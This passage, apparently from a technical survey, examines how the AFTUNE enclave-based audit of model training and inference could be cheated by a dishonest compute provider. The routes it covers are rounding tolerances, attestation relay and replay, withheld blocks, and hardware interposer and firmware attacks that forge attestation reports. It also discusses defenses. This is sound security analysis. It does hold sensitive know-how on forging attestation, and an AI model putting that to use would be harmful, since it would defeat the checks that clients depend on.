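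Smaller blocks reduce honest errors because the enclave performs fewer operations before it compares results. For Llama inference, using one layer per block instead of four raises the added response time from 4 to 14 percent and the records from 0.84 to 3.75 megabytes per request. Each check takes 6.3 seconds instead of 12.5.

The benefit of smaller blocks is uncertain, however, because they also give an attacker more boundaries to alter. Jin and colleagues found that the smallest change needed at any boundary fell as blocks became smaller. A client should compare honest errors with successful attacks at the chosen block size before assuming a smaller block is safer.

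### Reproducible arithmetic and recorded rounding

The client could eliminate the tolerance if both machines performed every operation in the same order and with the same rounding. Their results would then match to the last bit, and the enclave could compare hashes. Verde's software does this for GPUs, but AFTUNE would also need software that produces identical results on the enclave's processor. Yao and colleagues object that exact repetition requires abandoning the chip makers' well-tested software and doing extensive manual redesign.

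Another approach lets the machines differ slightly but has the provider record which way it rounded. Suppose the provider's GPU and the enclave both compute at high precision and then round to bfloat16. The GPU gets 257.0001 and rounds up to 258, while the enclave gets 256.9999, which would round down to 256. If the provider has recorded "up", the enclave accepts the record and also uses 258, because its own value is close enough to 257 that an honest GPU could have rounded either way. If the enclave had computed 256.3, it would reject the record because that value is too far from 257.

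This prevents small differences from growing, because both machines continue from the same rounded number. The provider still has a little freedom, because it can choose which way to round a value very close to the midpoint. It must also compute at higher precision, store its rounding decisions and commit to them before the client chooses a block. The amount of storage needed depends on how often the program rounds and whether the provider records every decision or only those near the midpoint.

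### Proofs with certified error bounds

A mathematical bound can replace a tolerance estimated from honest runs, but it must cover the hardware that the provider uses. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) argues that existing tools for verifying neural networks do not meet this requirement, because a bound on the full-precision output does not limit what a deployed machine computes.

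Limits calculated for single operations are practical but loose. TAO's were 100 to 1,000 times wider than the errors Yao and colleagues measured on transformers. TAO also uses tighter limits based on measured errors, but a committee with an honest majority has to settle disputes that rely on them. Someone also has to rerun the model to find an error, so the method mainly suits models with public weights.

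*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a system for proprietary models, combines such limits with zero-knowledge proofs. Song reports no false rejections in about 3.8 million tests on honest runs. The proofs cover a random sample of each response's computation, and a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU. Under the default settings, a provider can skip almost half of the work and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth makes the proof require about 6.6 times as much computation.

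Rounding tolerance can help a provider that wants to save money, as well as a saboteur. Song also measured how much computation a provider might skip while staying within the tolerance. Attention gives many earlier tokens almost no weight, so leaving them out can change the result by less than rounding does. On a model with 4 billion parameters, this could save 12 to 15 percent of the computation for texts of about 4,000 tokens, and 34 to 55 percent for texts of 16,000 to 32,000. These are upper limits, because they assume the provider already knows which tokens it can ignore. Recording one more value from the attention calculation reduced the possible savings to 6–8 percent for the shorter texts and 19–37 percent for the longer ones.

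Bounding the error in the final output would directly address the accumulation of small deviations. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), another design for proving inference, leaves the effect of these deviations across the whole network as an open problem. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) offers a theoretical solution, an interactive proof in which the client questions the provider over several rounds. The method uses the largest acceptable output error to set how strict each round must be. If the output error exceeds that limit, the client rejects the result except with a small, chosen probability. The provider's work grows almost in proportion to the size of the computation, but the method may still require too much computation to be practical for a large language model.

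A client using AFTUNE for inference should ask for float32. If the provider offers only bfloat16, the client should have the enclave run the most important requests in full. Long fine-tuning jobs are harder to protect because higher precision shrinks the permitted changes but does not stop them from adding up. Reproducible arithmetic would remove these changes but would roughly double computing time, according to Verde's figures.

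## Attacks that leave the enclave intact

Every AFTUNE check ends with a PASS or FAIL verdict, which reaches the client through the provider's network. The verdict is based on files from the provider's disks, and the provider decides when the enclave starts and stops. The provider can therefore cheat without breaking into the enclave, by interfering with its inputs or outputs.

### Relaying a genuine attestation

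Clients usually connect to an enclave with TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A TLS connection opens with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on encryption keys and the server signs part of the exchange with its private key. In attested TLS, the server also sends an attestation report. In a relay attack, that report comes from another machine:

1. The client connects to the address it has for the enclave and sends a nonce. An ordinary server belonging to the provider answers.
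2. That server passes the nonce to a genuine enclave.
3. The enclave returns a signed report with the right measurement and the client's nonce.
4. The ordinary server forwards the report, and the client accepts it because every value is correct.
5. The client now shares its encryption keys with the ordinary server, which can read its messages and invent the replies.

The ordinary server in an attack on AFTUNE could answer PASS to every request without checking anything. The client's logs would still show a valid attestation. The attack requires a genuine enclave running the right program, which the provider already has.

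*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) warned of relay attacks and proposed that the enclave put a fingerprint of its TLS public key in its attestation report. The client can then check that the same key signed the handshake. A server relaying the report cannot produce that signature without the enclave's private key.

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a formal analysis of this and other remedies from a paper by Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, accepted at the security conference ESORICS 2026. They used ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test seven ways of binding a report to a connection, and found that none prevented relaying. Four used a single value: the client's random number from the TLS handshake, a separate attestation nonce, the server's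 public key, or an "early exporter", which TLS derives at the start of the handshake. The other three combined these values.

The attacks differ in what they require. In slides for a July meeting, Sardar (2026) shows that an attacker can pass on a nonce. If the report contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. It might get this key through a bug in the enclave's program, or because the operator supplies it while the program is running. Binding the report to the key still stops a provider that cannot get the private key. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a design for proving which organization owns a machine, counts such bindings as robust for this reason.

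Sardar and colleagues give reason for caution about the key used in attested TLS. The enclave's software usually generates this key, and some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success, which might make the key guessable. The researchers do not claim that this has happened in any particular attested TLS system.

One recommended defense against a server in the middle is to attest after the handshake, when the report can include a value derived from the connection's shared secrets. The server has one connection to the client and another to the enclave, each with different secrets, so a report made for one connection does not match the other.

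### Affected systems and proposed standards

The best-documented case is a flaw in Cocos AI, a platform for running AI workloads in confidential virtual machines. The researchers informed the vendor in October 2025, and the flaw entered the public vulnerability catalog in March 2026 as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The US government's record, NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as vulnerable on both AMD and Intel hardware. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the attack as difficult and requiring local access with some privileges, both of which a cloud provider already has.

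Sardar and colleagues also list Edgeless Systems' Contrast, software from Privasys, and Meta's AI system. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* identifies Meta's system as Private Processing for WhatsApp. In September 2026, Privasys moved to attestation after the handshake. As of that month, the researchers considered Contrast and Meta's system still vulnerable. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system extensively without finding the relay attacks, according to an abstract for *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*.

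Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* describes the findings and the limits of the company's design. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the flaw is in how these systems bind attestation to a connection and does not compromise the hardware's root of trust. He works for Anjuna, which says its own product already avoids the problem, but the vulnerability record supports him on this point.

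The Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is developing a standard for attested TLS. One vulnerable proposal was withdrawn in July 2026. A successor adds attestation after the handshake but keeps the earlier step, which Sardar and colleagues consider needless complexity. Their document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper without official standing, so whether the earlier step is needed remains an open question.

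A related attack, diversion, sends the client to a genuine enclave on the wrong machine. Measurement doesn't reveal the switch because it identifies the program but not where it runs. *TEE Anchor* proposes that a trustworthy organization vouch for the machine, but this does not help an AFTUNE client whose adversary owns the data center.

### A verdict that survives relaying

A provider that "controls everything outside the enclave", including the network and the ordinary server, can carry out a relay attack. Jin and colleagues do not specify a defense. They assume that the client can verify the enclave and establish a secure channel to it, but a relay attack undermines that assumption.

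AFTUNE could avoid depending on the channel, because its verdicts need to be authentic but not secret. An attestation report has a field for data that the enclave chooses. The enclave could use this field to produce

Sign(*m*, H(*n* ‖ *b* ‖ *c* ‖ *s* ‖ *v*))

Here *m* is the enclave's measurement, *n* the client's nonce, *b* the block's position in the job, *c* the hash of the client's list of commitments, *s* the settings and *v* the verdict. A server relaying this report could discard it, but any change would invalidate the signature. Imamura's signed audit reports take a similar form. The protection holds only while the attestation key stays secret.

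### Replay and rollback

*PRA-TLS* (2026), a design for attesting client programs, distinguishes relay from replay, in which an attacker answers a new request with old evidence. A new random nonce for each request prevents replay because an old report won't match it. Without one, a provider could record one attestation report, shut down the enclave and present the same report for months.

Verdicts also need protection against replay. Suppose an enclave passes block 20 in March, and in June the client asks it to check block 90, which is corrupt. If a verdict is only a signed PASS, the provider can resend the March verdict. A fresh secure channel would prevent this, but a client that keeps verdicts as evidence needs each one to identify its job and block. AFTUNE's pseudocode returns PASS or FAIL without a nonce or an identifier.

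A provider can present an old checkpoint as a current one. The client's list of commitments prevents this if the list is ordered and the enclave checks that each hash belongs to the right step and layer. AFTUNE's pseudocode omits that check.

Rollback can also happen during inference. If a client fine-tunes its model in March and again in June, the provider could keep serving the March version, which has a genuine hash and may have passed a full audit. AFTUNE's inference check can expose the substitution if the client supplies the June hash and no longer accepts the March one.

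Some enclaves have to keep data between sessions, such as a list of the model versions their owner has withdrawn. They save it in an encrypted file on the provider's disk, and the provider can replace that file with last week's copy without being able to read either. An enclave can detect the old copy with a monotonic counter, a number in protected hardware that can only go up. The enclave increases the counter whenever it saves and writes the new value in the file. If the file contains 41 and the counter is at 42, the enclave rejects the file. The counter has to be outside the provider's control, or the provider could reset it.

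AFTUNE's checking enclave does not need a counter. It can start fresh for each block, because the client holds the hashes. Replay and rollback of files and messages are in scope, and AFTUNE answers them if the client keeps its list in order and each verdict names what it covers. (Replaying the enclave's encrypted memory requires an attack on the hardware.)

### Withheld evidence

A provider that cannot falsify a check may try to prevent it. Suppose the client audits random blocks of a job and picks another at random whenever the provider says one is missing. A provider that corrupted half of the job could report a disk fault each time the client chose a corrupt block, and it would pass every audit.

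The provider can also wait until the enclave has finished, discard a FAIL verdict and report that the machine crashed. The client should then repeat the check on the same block, using another machine if necessary. If the client chose a different block after each crash, the provider could keep reporting crashes until a clean block came up. If the deadline passes without a verdict, the client has to count the block as failed.

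Excusing the provider from producing even one block weakens the audit. If a tenth of the blocks are corrupt, the chance that 29 random checks expose the provider falls from 95 to 80 percent, because the sample must now contain at least two corrupt blocks. Restoring the 95 percent chance takes 46 checks. A provider that corrupted only one block would never be caught, because it could always fail to produce that block.

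Under a strict rule, an honest provider can fail an audit because of real faults. If disk failures destroyed 0.1 percent of its blocks, it would have about a 3 percent chance of failing an audit of 29 blocks. Its chance of failing would rise to about 90 percent in an audit of 2,344 blocks, one from each group of steps in the 100,000-example job. Keeping a second, independent copy with the same loss rate would reduce that 90 percent to about 0.2 percent, but would double the storage to about 40 terabytes.

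The provider may be able to rebuild a lost file instead, just as it reconstructs the states between checkpoints in Jin and colleagues' method. The rebuilt file must again match the original hash exactly, so even an honest provider may fail if it has since replaced its GPUs or updated their software. The provider should therefore keep a compatible machine available until the audit period ends.

A long deadline for rebuilding does not help a provider that committed to false records, because the files it produces must still match the hashes it already sent. The provider can still benefit from the delay if the client has paid in full, so the contract could let the client hold back part of the price until the audit is complete. The provider needs protection too, since a client could falsely claim that a verdict never arrived. Posting signed verdicts to a public log would settle such disputes.

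The provider's stated powers clearly allow it to withhold blocks. AFTUNE does not address this, because Jin and colleagues set no deadline and do not say how to treat a missing block. The hardware does not guarantee availability, so the contract has to cover it.

### Wrong inputs to a sound enclave

An enclave that runs correctly can still give a misleading verdict if its settings are wrong. With a learning rate of zero, for example, it would accept an untrained model, much as in the Proof-of-Learning forgery that uses a rate close to zero. An enclave that tolerated a relative error of 2 would accept records that the provider had made up, because even two unrelated arrays of random numbers, centered on zero and similar in magnitude, have a relative error of about 1.4.

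In AFTUNE, the client specifies the verification task and so can presumably supply these settings. The pseudocode lists the tolerance and committed hashes as inputs but does not specify who provides them. If the provider could supply the hashes, it could compute new ones to match any false file. A signed verdict that covers the settings and the list of commitments would let the client confirm that the enclave used the right ones.

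A provider could also construct a file that exploits a bug in the checking program. For instance, if the program doesn't check the length given at the start of the file, a false length might make it overwrite part of its own memory and give the provider control of the verdict. The attestation report could still look normal, because the hardware measured the program at launch, before the exploit ran.

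*EXIA*, by Huang, Kao and colleagues, addresses this kind of attack by recording a hash of every input that enters the enclave, in order. A more privileged component keeps the record, so a compromised program cannot edit it. The user computes the expected record from the inputs they sent and compares it with the one the component kept. The method increased the training time of a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters by 0.47 percent.

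Checking input files against hashes works when the verifier knows what the inputs should be. AFTUNE's client knows most of them only as hashes that the provider computed, so a malicious file would match its hash if the provider had committed to it in advance. The checking program therefore has to treat every file as potentially malicious and reject any array that doesn't have the expected size and format.

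The provider can supply bad inputs. AFTUNE's comparisons catch false training values in the blocks they check, but Jin and colleagues do not discuss files that attack the checking program.

### Misread reports and reproducible builds

A client can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct report. Imamura describes Confidential Containers, a system that runs packaged programs inside a confidential virtual machine. A policy lists the programs that may run. The launch measurement covers the software that enforces this policy, but the policy's hash is in a separate field. A client that checks only the measurement learns that some policy is in force but not which programs it allows.

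Even a complete comparison provides little assurance if the client gets the expected measurement from the provider, because the provider could supply a checking program that always returns PASS. Someone has to match the measurement to reviewed source code.

Reproducible builds let outsiders make the connection. Compiling the same source code twice often gives different files, because the compiler may include the time, a directory name or a list of files in varying order, and the hashes then differ too. A reproducible build removes these variations:

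1. The developer publishes the source code, the exact versions of the compiler and libraries, and the build settings.
2. Reviewers read the source code and look for faults.
3. Several parties build the program independently and calculate the measurement that the hardware would report.
4. If their results agree, the client adopts that value and rejects enclaves that report any other.

If the developer publishes the compiled program, a client can measure it without building it first. But reviewers would then have to inspect machine code, which is much harder to read than source code.

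The phrase "controls everything outside the enclave" leaves unclear whether this attack is in scope, because the false program runs inside. Jin and colleagues have published their code and assume that the client can verify the measurement, but they do not explain how the client obtains the expected value. A careful client should get that value from a reproducible build that someone other than the provider has reviewed.

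Proprietary models raise a further difficulty because the enclave needs the model's architecture to recompute a block, and the provider may want to keep that architecture secret. Reviewers can see the architecture if it is part of the public program, but if the enclave loads it from a private file, the provider could define a false layer that simply returns the recorded answer. The provider would at least have to commit to that file when it publishes the base model's hash, but someone would still have to examine the file's contents.

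When the code must stay private, one option is an attestable build, which Imamura takes from Hugenroth and colleagues. An enclave compiles the code and signs a statement linking the hash of the source to the measurement of the finished program. An audit inside an enclave, like the one described earlier for model weights, can then cover the same source. The client sees neither the source nor the program, but it can confirm that the build and audit statements refer to the same source and that the running enclave has the stated measurement. The program that runs the build must be open to inspection, and a malicious compiler would defeat the method.

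## Attacks on enclave hardware and firmware that the threat models exclude

Relay attacks, replay attacks and false settings don't stop an enclave from working as its maker intended. AFTUNE assumes that the enclave always works as intended. Jin and colleagues exclude every attack on the enclave, whether through software or through a circuit board fitted to the memory slots. Intel and AMD exclude only certain physical attacks, and they design their enclaves to withstand an operator who controls the host's software.

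AFTUNE's guarantee fails if the provider breaks into the enclave, whether from its own software or with a circuit board. The chip maker treats a flaw that allows the software attack as a defect and tries to repair it, but has already said that its product does not protect against the circuit-board attack. A client can therefore expect patches only for software attacks.

### What the chip makers promise

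In October 2025, AMD responded to an attack called TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP" and that the company plans no mitigation.

Intel had already called two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, "outside the scope of the boundary of protection" that its memory encryption offers. It said this encryption provides "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept to that position for the newer TEE.fail attack. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, Intel and AMD also placed DDRop, a September 2026 attack, outside their threat models.

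In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) lists the protections that SGX and TDX offer in two modes. TDX uses logical integrity by default, and cryptographic integrity is a stricter option.

| Protection | Software attacks, either mode | Physical attacks, logical integrity | Physical attacks, cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Integrity | Yes | No | Partial |
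| Protection against replay | Yes | No | No |

AFTUNE depends mainly on integrity, which is where Intel promises least against someone with physical access.

### Memory encryption that repeats itself

The physical attacks all exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. Intel's processors use AES-XTS, which is deterministic, so the same data stored at the same address under the same key always gives the same ciphertext. If an enclave repeatedly stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, someone watching the memory traffic sees only two patterns, say 7f3a and c219. Once they learn that 7f3a meant "yes" on one occasion, they can read every later answer without the key.

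Intel calls such a list of patterns a dictionary. The encryption works on 16-byte blocks, so an observer can build a separate dictionary for each block. Intel notes that mixing a random value into the data just once merely makes the dictionary larger. A program that adds a new random value at every write is better protected but needs more memory.

Server memory encryption also lacks freshness, the guarantee that data read from memory is the latest version written. If memory holds an encrypted 41 and the enclave's write of 42 never arrives, the enclave later reads 41. The old ciphertext still decrypts correctly, so the enclave does not detect the error.

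*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) describes deterministic encryption as a step back from SGX on personal computers, which protected at most 512 megabytes of memory. The server version raised that limit to a terabyte but dropped the protection against replay. A processor can protect against replay by arranging check values for its memory in a tree, much like a Merkle tree, and keeping the root on the chip. But it then has to check a path through the tree on every memory read, which slows down machines with a lot of memory.

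Chip makers partly compensate by restricting access to the ciphertext. In a 2025 thesis, Wilke explains that SGX and TDX prevent the host's software from reading or writing it, while SEV-SNP restricted only writing. AMD has since added an option, ciphertext hiding, that also restricts reading. These restrictions do not stop a device outside the processor from accessing the ciphertext. Wilke used brief access to the memory modules to give protected memory a second address, which bypassed SEV-SNP's restriction and made it possible to forge attestation reports.

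### Interposers on older memory

An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. WireTap and Battering RAM, both from 2025, used interposers on DDR4, the older of the two memory types now common in servers.

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used a passive interposer, which only observed traffic, to build a dictionary of data protected by SGX. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an active one. The Hacker News (2025) reports that this $50 interposer behaved normally during startup and passed all the trust checks. Then, at the flip of a switch, it redirected protected addresses to memory that the attacker controlled, which let the attacker corrupt encrypted data or replay old versions of it on both SGX and SEV-SNP.

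Intel acknowledges that attackers can use either method to target SGX attestation keys. One stolen key could cause widespread damage. Keysight (2025) explains that every SGX machine has its own key, so a leak compromises only that processor's identity. However, it adds that a remote client can't tell whether a report came from an enclave or from someone holding the stolen key. An attacker therefore needs to break only one machine, located anywhere.

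Keysight's article, dated October 22, stated that the two attacks did not directly apply to the newer DDR5 memory or to TDX. Six days later, TEE.fail extended the passive attack to both.

### Stolen keys on current servers

Chuang and colleagues built their DDR5 interposer for under $1,000, with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The interposer could observe only one of a server's 16 or more memory channels, but that was enough because an operator who controls the host's software can decide which data passes through that channel.

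The attack targeted the machine's provisioning key, which certifies its attestation key. When Intel's software signs something with this key, it repeatedly looks up entries in a small table, and the key's digits determine which entries it needs. The encryption is deterministic, so the observer could recognize the entries and work out the digits from a single signing operation.

With the provisioning key, the researchers could certify their own attestation keys and sign a report for any program on any computer, without an enclave. Intel's service still listed the machine as up to date, so a client that checked the certificates would have found nothing wrong. A carefully written checking program would not prevent this, because the attack targets Intel's own signing software.

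TEE.fail also affects clients that ask for the whole job to run inside an enclave with a GPU. Chuang and colleagues presented a valid NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own. They then ran two applications without protection, one of them an interface to a language model, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation. Gu and colleagues had concluded that compromising the processor's virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection, and this attack did not even need a protected virtual machine.

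The researchers extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, even though ciphertext hiding was available. That key is less valuable to an attacker than the hardware's attestation key, but the attack would matter if AFTUNE's checking program signed its verdicts with its own key.

### Dropped writes

Researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google developed DDRop, which they call the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read its data. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the interposer costs under $200 and that the attacker needs control of the server's software and brief access to the machine.

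The board makes a memory module silently discard a write, so the processor later reads the old value. On TDX, the attack targets page tables, which determine what memory a virtual machine may use. TDX's trusted firmware clears a page table before use. When DDRop dropped those writes, data that the attacker had left there earlier stayed in place, and the attacker's virtual machine could reach any memory on the server.

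The researchers then read another virtual machine's private memory. They switched a virtual machine into debug mode, copied its contents and restored the original data, which left the victim with no sign of tampering. They also overwrote a virtual machine's launch measurement.

The last result is the most serious for AFTUNE. A provider could start a program that returns PASS for every request and replace its measurement with that of the genuine checking program. The hardware would then sign a false report with its real key, so the provider would not need to steal the key.

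SC Media reports that DDRop has a more limited effect on SEV-SNP and that no simple software patch can fix it on any of the three systems.

### Software attacks on AMD's enclaves

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that breaks SEV-SNP without an interposer. It uses only the hypervisor and the UEFI, the firmware that starts the machine, both of which a cloud provider controls.

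SEV-SNP relies on a table that records the owner of each page of memory and who may write to it. A security processor on the chip fills in this table at startup, but the UEFI sets some of the rules that route data around the chip. In one attack, researchers altered the UEFI to change those rules and keep the security processor's entries from reaching memory. The security processor still reported success, and the host could then rewrite the table.

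They used this power in two ways. In the first, they started a harmless virtual machine and copied its measurement, then started a different virtual machine and inserted the copied measurement just before the client asked for a report. The hardware signed a report that described the harmless virtual machine, and the method worked every time. In the second, they switched on debug mode after attestation, when the client was no longer checking. Over 1,006 trials this took an average of 1.59 milliseconds, and the victim could not detect the failed attempts.

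AMD's threat model explicitly treats the UEFI as untrusted, so the Fabricked attack violated a security guarantee AMD had made, and AMD patched the flaw. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* dates the private disclosure to August 2025 and the public advisory to April 2026, with firmware updates for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it during those eight months.

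Tom's Hardware advises customers to ask their cloud provider whether it has installed the update. A client that suspects its provider can't rely on the answer, but AMD's attestation reports include the version of the security firmware, so the client can reject reports from versions older than the fix. The client should also repeat any audit that ran on an unpatched machine.

*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes a later attack, related to Fabricked, in which a hypervisor can make the security processor write values that the attacker chooses. In November 2026, a team at ETH Zurich disclosed another attack, Mior, which XCA's *Mior* (2026) classes as software-only. Mior sends the security processor's writes to a graphics card that the attacker controls. The researchers believe that the security processor reads the values back to check them, and the card can return the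 expected values.

The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior reached a virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts and could also forge attestation reports. Mior has a different cause from Fabricked, so the April patch does not address it. AMD lists security firmware for Mior dated August 12, but did not plan to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware until December.

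StackWarp, an attack from the CISPA research center in Germany, lets a malicious host change which instructions a program executes inside a confidential virtual machine, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). The provider could therefore let the genuine checking program start and produce a truthful attestation report, then corrupt its verdict. AMD released microcode updates in July and October 2025. One of the researchers advised operators to consider temporarily turning off hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a processor core, for virtual machines with especially high integrity requirements.

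AFTUNE's tests used Intel processors, which these software attacks do not affect. Schlüter and colleagues could not run similar experiments on TDX because Intel does not document how its hardware checks memory routing. They mention a Google review that found no weakness in TDX to a malicious UEFI but also listed the missing documentation as a problem. Intel may have a better record partly because its design is hard to examine.

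The table compares the attacks that bear most directly on attestation.

| Attack | What it needs | Systems affected | What it achieves | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Passive interposer on DDR4 | SGX | Reads protected data and can expose attestation keys | Out of scope for Intel |
| Battering RAM | $50 interposer on DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Corrupts or replays encrypted memory | Out of scope for Intel, which suggests its stricter mode on newer processors |
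| TEE.fail | Equipment under $1,000, DDR5, control of software | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Forges Intel reports on any computer | Out of scope for both makers |
| DDRop | Interposer under $200, DDR5, control of software | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Changes a TDX launch measurement | Out of scope for both makers |
| Fabricked | Control of hypervisor and UEFI | SEV-SNP | Forges reports, reads and changes memory | Patched in April 2026 |
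| Mior | Control of hypervisor and UEFI, a device such as a graphics card | SEV-SNP | Forges reports, reads and changes memory | Fixes from August to December 2026 |

### A passing verdict for every block

A provider that can forge attestation reports doesn't have to run AFTUNE's checks. When the client asks about a block, the provider can write PASS, add the client's nonce and the expected measurement, and sign the report. It can do this without loading the block, or even having trained the model. Putting the verdict inside the signed report protects it from a network relay, but not from a provider that holds the signing key.

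If the provider can forge verdicts, a client that checks all the blocks learns no more than one that checks a single block. The formula that relates the sampling rate to a corrupt block's chance of escaping detection assumes that every check of a corrupt block fails, but a provider that forges verdicts can make every check pass.

A client usually doesn't know whether its provider can do this. Let *f* be the probability that it can, and *p* the chance of detection that the sampling formula gives. The overall chance of detection is then

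(1 − *f*) × *p*

Suppose the client estimates *f* at 10 percent. If the provider skipped half the steps of the Llama job, checking 5 percent of the blocks gives *p* = 99.3 percent and an overall chance of 89.4 percent. Checking every block raises the overall chance only to 90 percent. Beyond a fairly small sample, the client would gain more from reducing *f* than from running more checks.

Penalties also fail to deter a provider that knows it can forge reports, because its own risk of detection is close to zero and no loss that the contract imposes will outweigh the gain. TEE.fail's equipment costs less than a fifth of the $5,000 that the provider saved by skipping half of the job in the earlier example, and the stolen key would work for later jobs until Intel revoked it. The provider also needs people who can carry out the attack and will keep quiet about it, and they would probably cost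 more than the equipment.

Some of the client's evidence survives such an attack, because the provider must still send commitments that pass the client's hash comparisons and cannot change them later. A provider that forges its records escapes detection only as long as it controls where the checks run. If it filled the records with random numbers, for example, and the client later had the same blocks checked on a machine that the provider could not tamper with, those checks would fail at once.

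### Physical access and the suspected provider

Chuang and colleagues point out that chip makers design server enclaves for data centers and rely on the operator to keep intruders away from the hardware, while many applications use enclaves precisely to avoid trusting the operator. The researchers advise that users "must ensure they trust their cloud".

AFTUNE's clients pay for an audit because they do not trust the provider, yet the audit is sound only if the provider protects the machine from physical attack, including by its own staff. The threat model assumes the adversary controls everything outside the enclave, which would seem to include the memory modules, but it excludes physical attacks on them.

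Defenders of the arrangement can reply that the attacks are harder in practice than in a laboratory. Large data centers have guards, cameras and records of who opened which machine. DDRop requires both control of the software and access to the hardware, and a big company can give these to different people. A company that ordered such an attack would have to rely on several employees to stay silent, and exposure could cost it far more than one client's fees. This is a fairly strong defense when a large cloud company faces a single dishonest technician.

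The case for excluding physical attacks is weaker when one insider, or two who cooperate, have both administrative and physical access. At a small hosting company, the engineer who manages the hypervisor may also replace faulty memory. The company may have little reputation to lose and may rent space in a building where no one inspects its machines. Chuang and colleagues describe blockchain networks that accept a machine from any location if it presents a valid report, so the machine may not be in a guarded building.

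A government could order a provider to cooperate and forbid it to tell anyone. The provider's fear of exposure would then protect the client much less, because the provider may have no lawful way to refuse. A government could also tamper with a server before delivery, when the data center's guards are not yet protecting it.

TEE.fail exposes a further gap in the defense. A provider could extract a key from a second-hand server in an office, without bringing an interposer into its data center, and sign reports that appear to come from an enclave. Guards at the data center would protect the client only if the client could tell which machine had signed a report.

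### Proof of location and ownership

Chuang and colleagues report that, after the disclosure of TEE.fail, some deployments began to check where an enclave's hardware was. A stricter version accepts only a list of processors that someone has confirmed are in a secure place. The certificates behind an attestation report identify the processor, so the client would reject a report signed with a key from an unlisted server. The attacker would have to steal a key from a listed machine, which should be behind the data center's guards.

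*Proof of Cloud* links the virtual machine's report to one from a TPM, a separate security chip that identifies the cloud company's machine, so the client can confirm that both reports come from the same computer. In *TEE Anchor*, the organization that runs the machine endorses it. Intel similarly suggests that platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold.

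All of these methods require the client to trust whoever confirms the location or endorses the machine, so they don't help if that is the provider. A list can also go out of date when a machine moves, and the client can't tell from it whether someone extracted a processor's key before the machine reached the data center.

The methods are much more useful when the provider does not own the hardware. Many AI companies rent their machines from a larger cloud company. If the client distrusts the AI company but not the cloud company, the cloud company can vouch for the machine, and the AI company has no opportunity to fit an interposer. Renting may also prevent attacks such as Fabricked because, as Schlüter and colleagues note, cloud companies restrict customers' ability to replace the firmware on rented machines. The client still has to trust that the two companies will not collude, much as Verde's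 clients must trust that their providers will not all collude.

### Checking on a neutral machine

A client can also move the checks away from the provider. Imamura recommends a neutral host for auditing a model's behavior, and AFTUNE also suits this arrangement because its checks are separate from the training. The provider could keep training on its own GPUs and send only the sampled blocks to an enclave on someone else's machine.

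Auditing a 5 percent sample would require moving fewer files than a full audit. Each block of the Llama job has about 2 gigabytes of parameters, so the sample's seven blocks contain about 14 gigabytes, plus activations and gradients, compared with the 146 gigabytes the provider stores for the whole run. The client would still have to confirm that the report came from the neutral host's processor, because the provider could use a stolen key to answer in the host's place.

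Under this arrangement, a provider that wanted a false verdict would need the neutral host's help or a way into the host's machine. But the provider takes on a new risk, because the host could use an interposer to read the blocks inside the enclave. Seven random blocks would on average include about five of the model's eight layer groups. A provider with a valuable secret model may well refuse, or accept only a host that it also trusts.

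If the weights are not secret, the client can recompute blocks on its own computer without an enclave. For secret weights, a host that both sides trust seems the best of these remedies, because the party with physical access to the hardware then has no motive to falsify the audit. It also costs little beyond transferring files and renting an ordinary server with processor enclaves.

### Stronger memory protection

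Intel's cryptographic integrity mode makes some physical attacks harder. When the processor writes a line of memory, it also stores a short authentication code computed from the encrypted data, its address and a secret key. When it reads the line, it recomputes the code and rejects the data if the result doesn't match the stored code. The code takes up space normally used to correct memory errors, so the machine becomes somewhat less reliable.

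Intel recommends this mode against attacks like Battering RAM. These attacks redirect memory addresses, and data from another address has the wrong code. Intel offers the mode on fifth-generation Xeon processors and some Xeon 6 models. WireTap and Battering RAM affected third-generation machines, so a provider that still uses those would probably have to replace them to get the mode.

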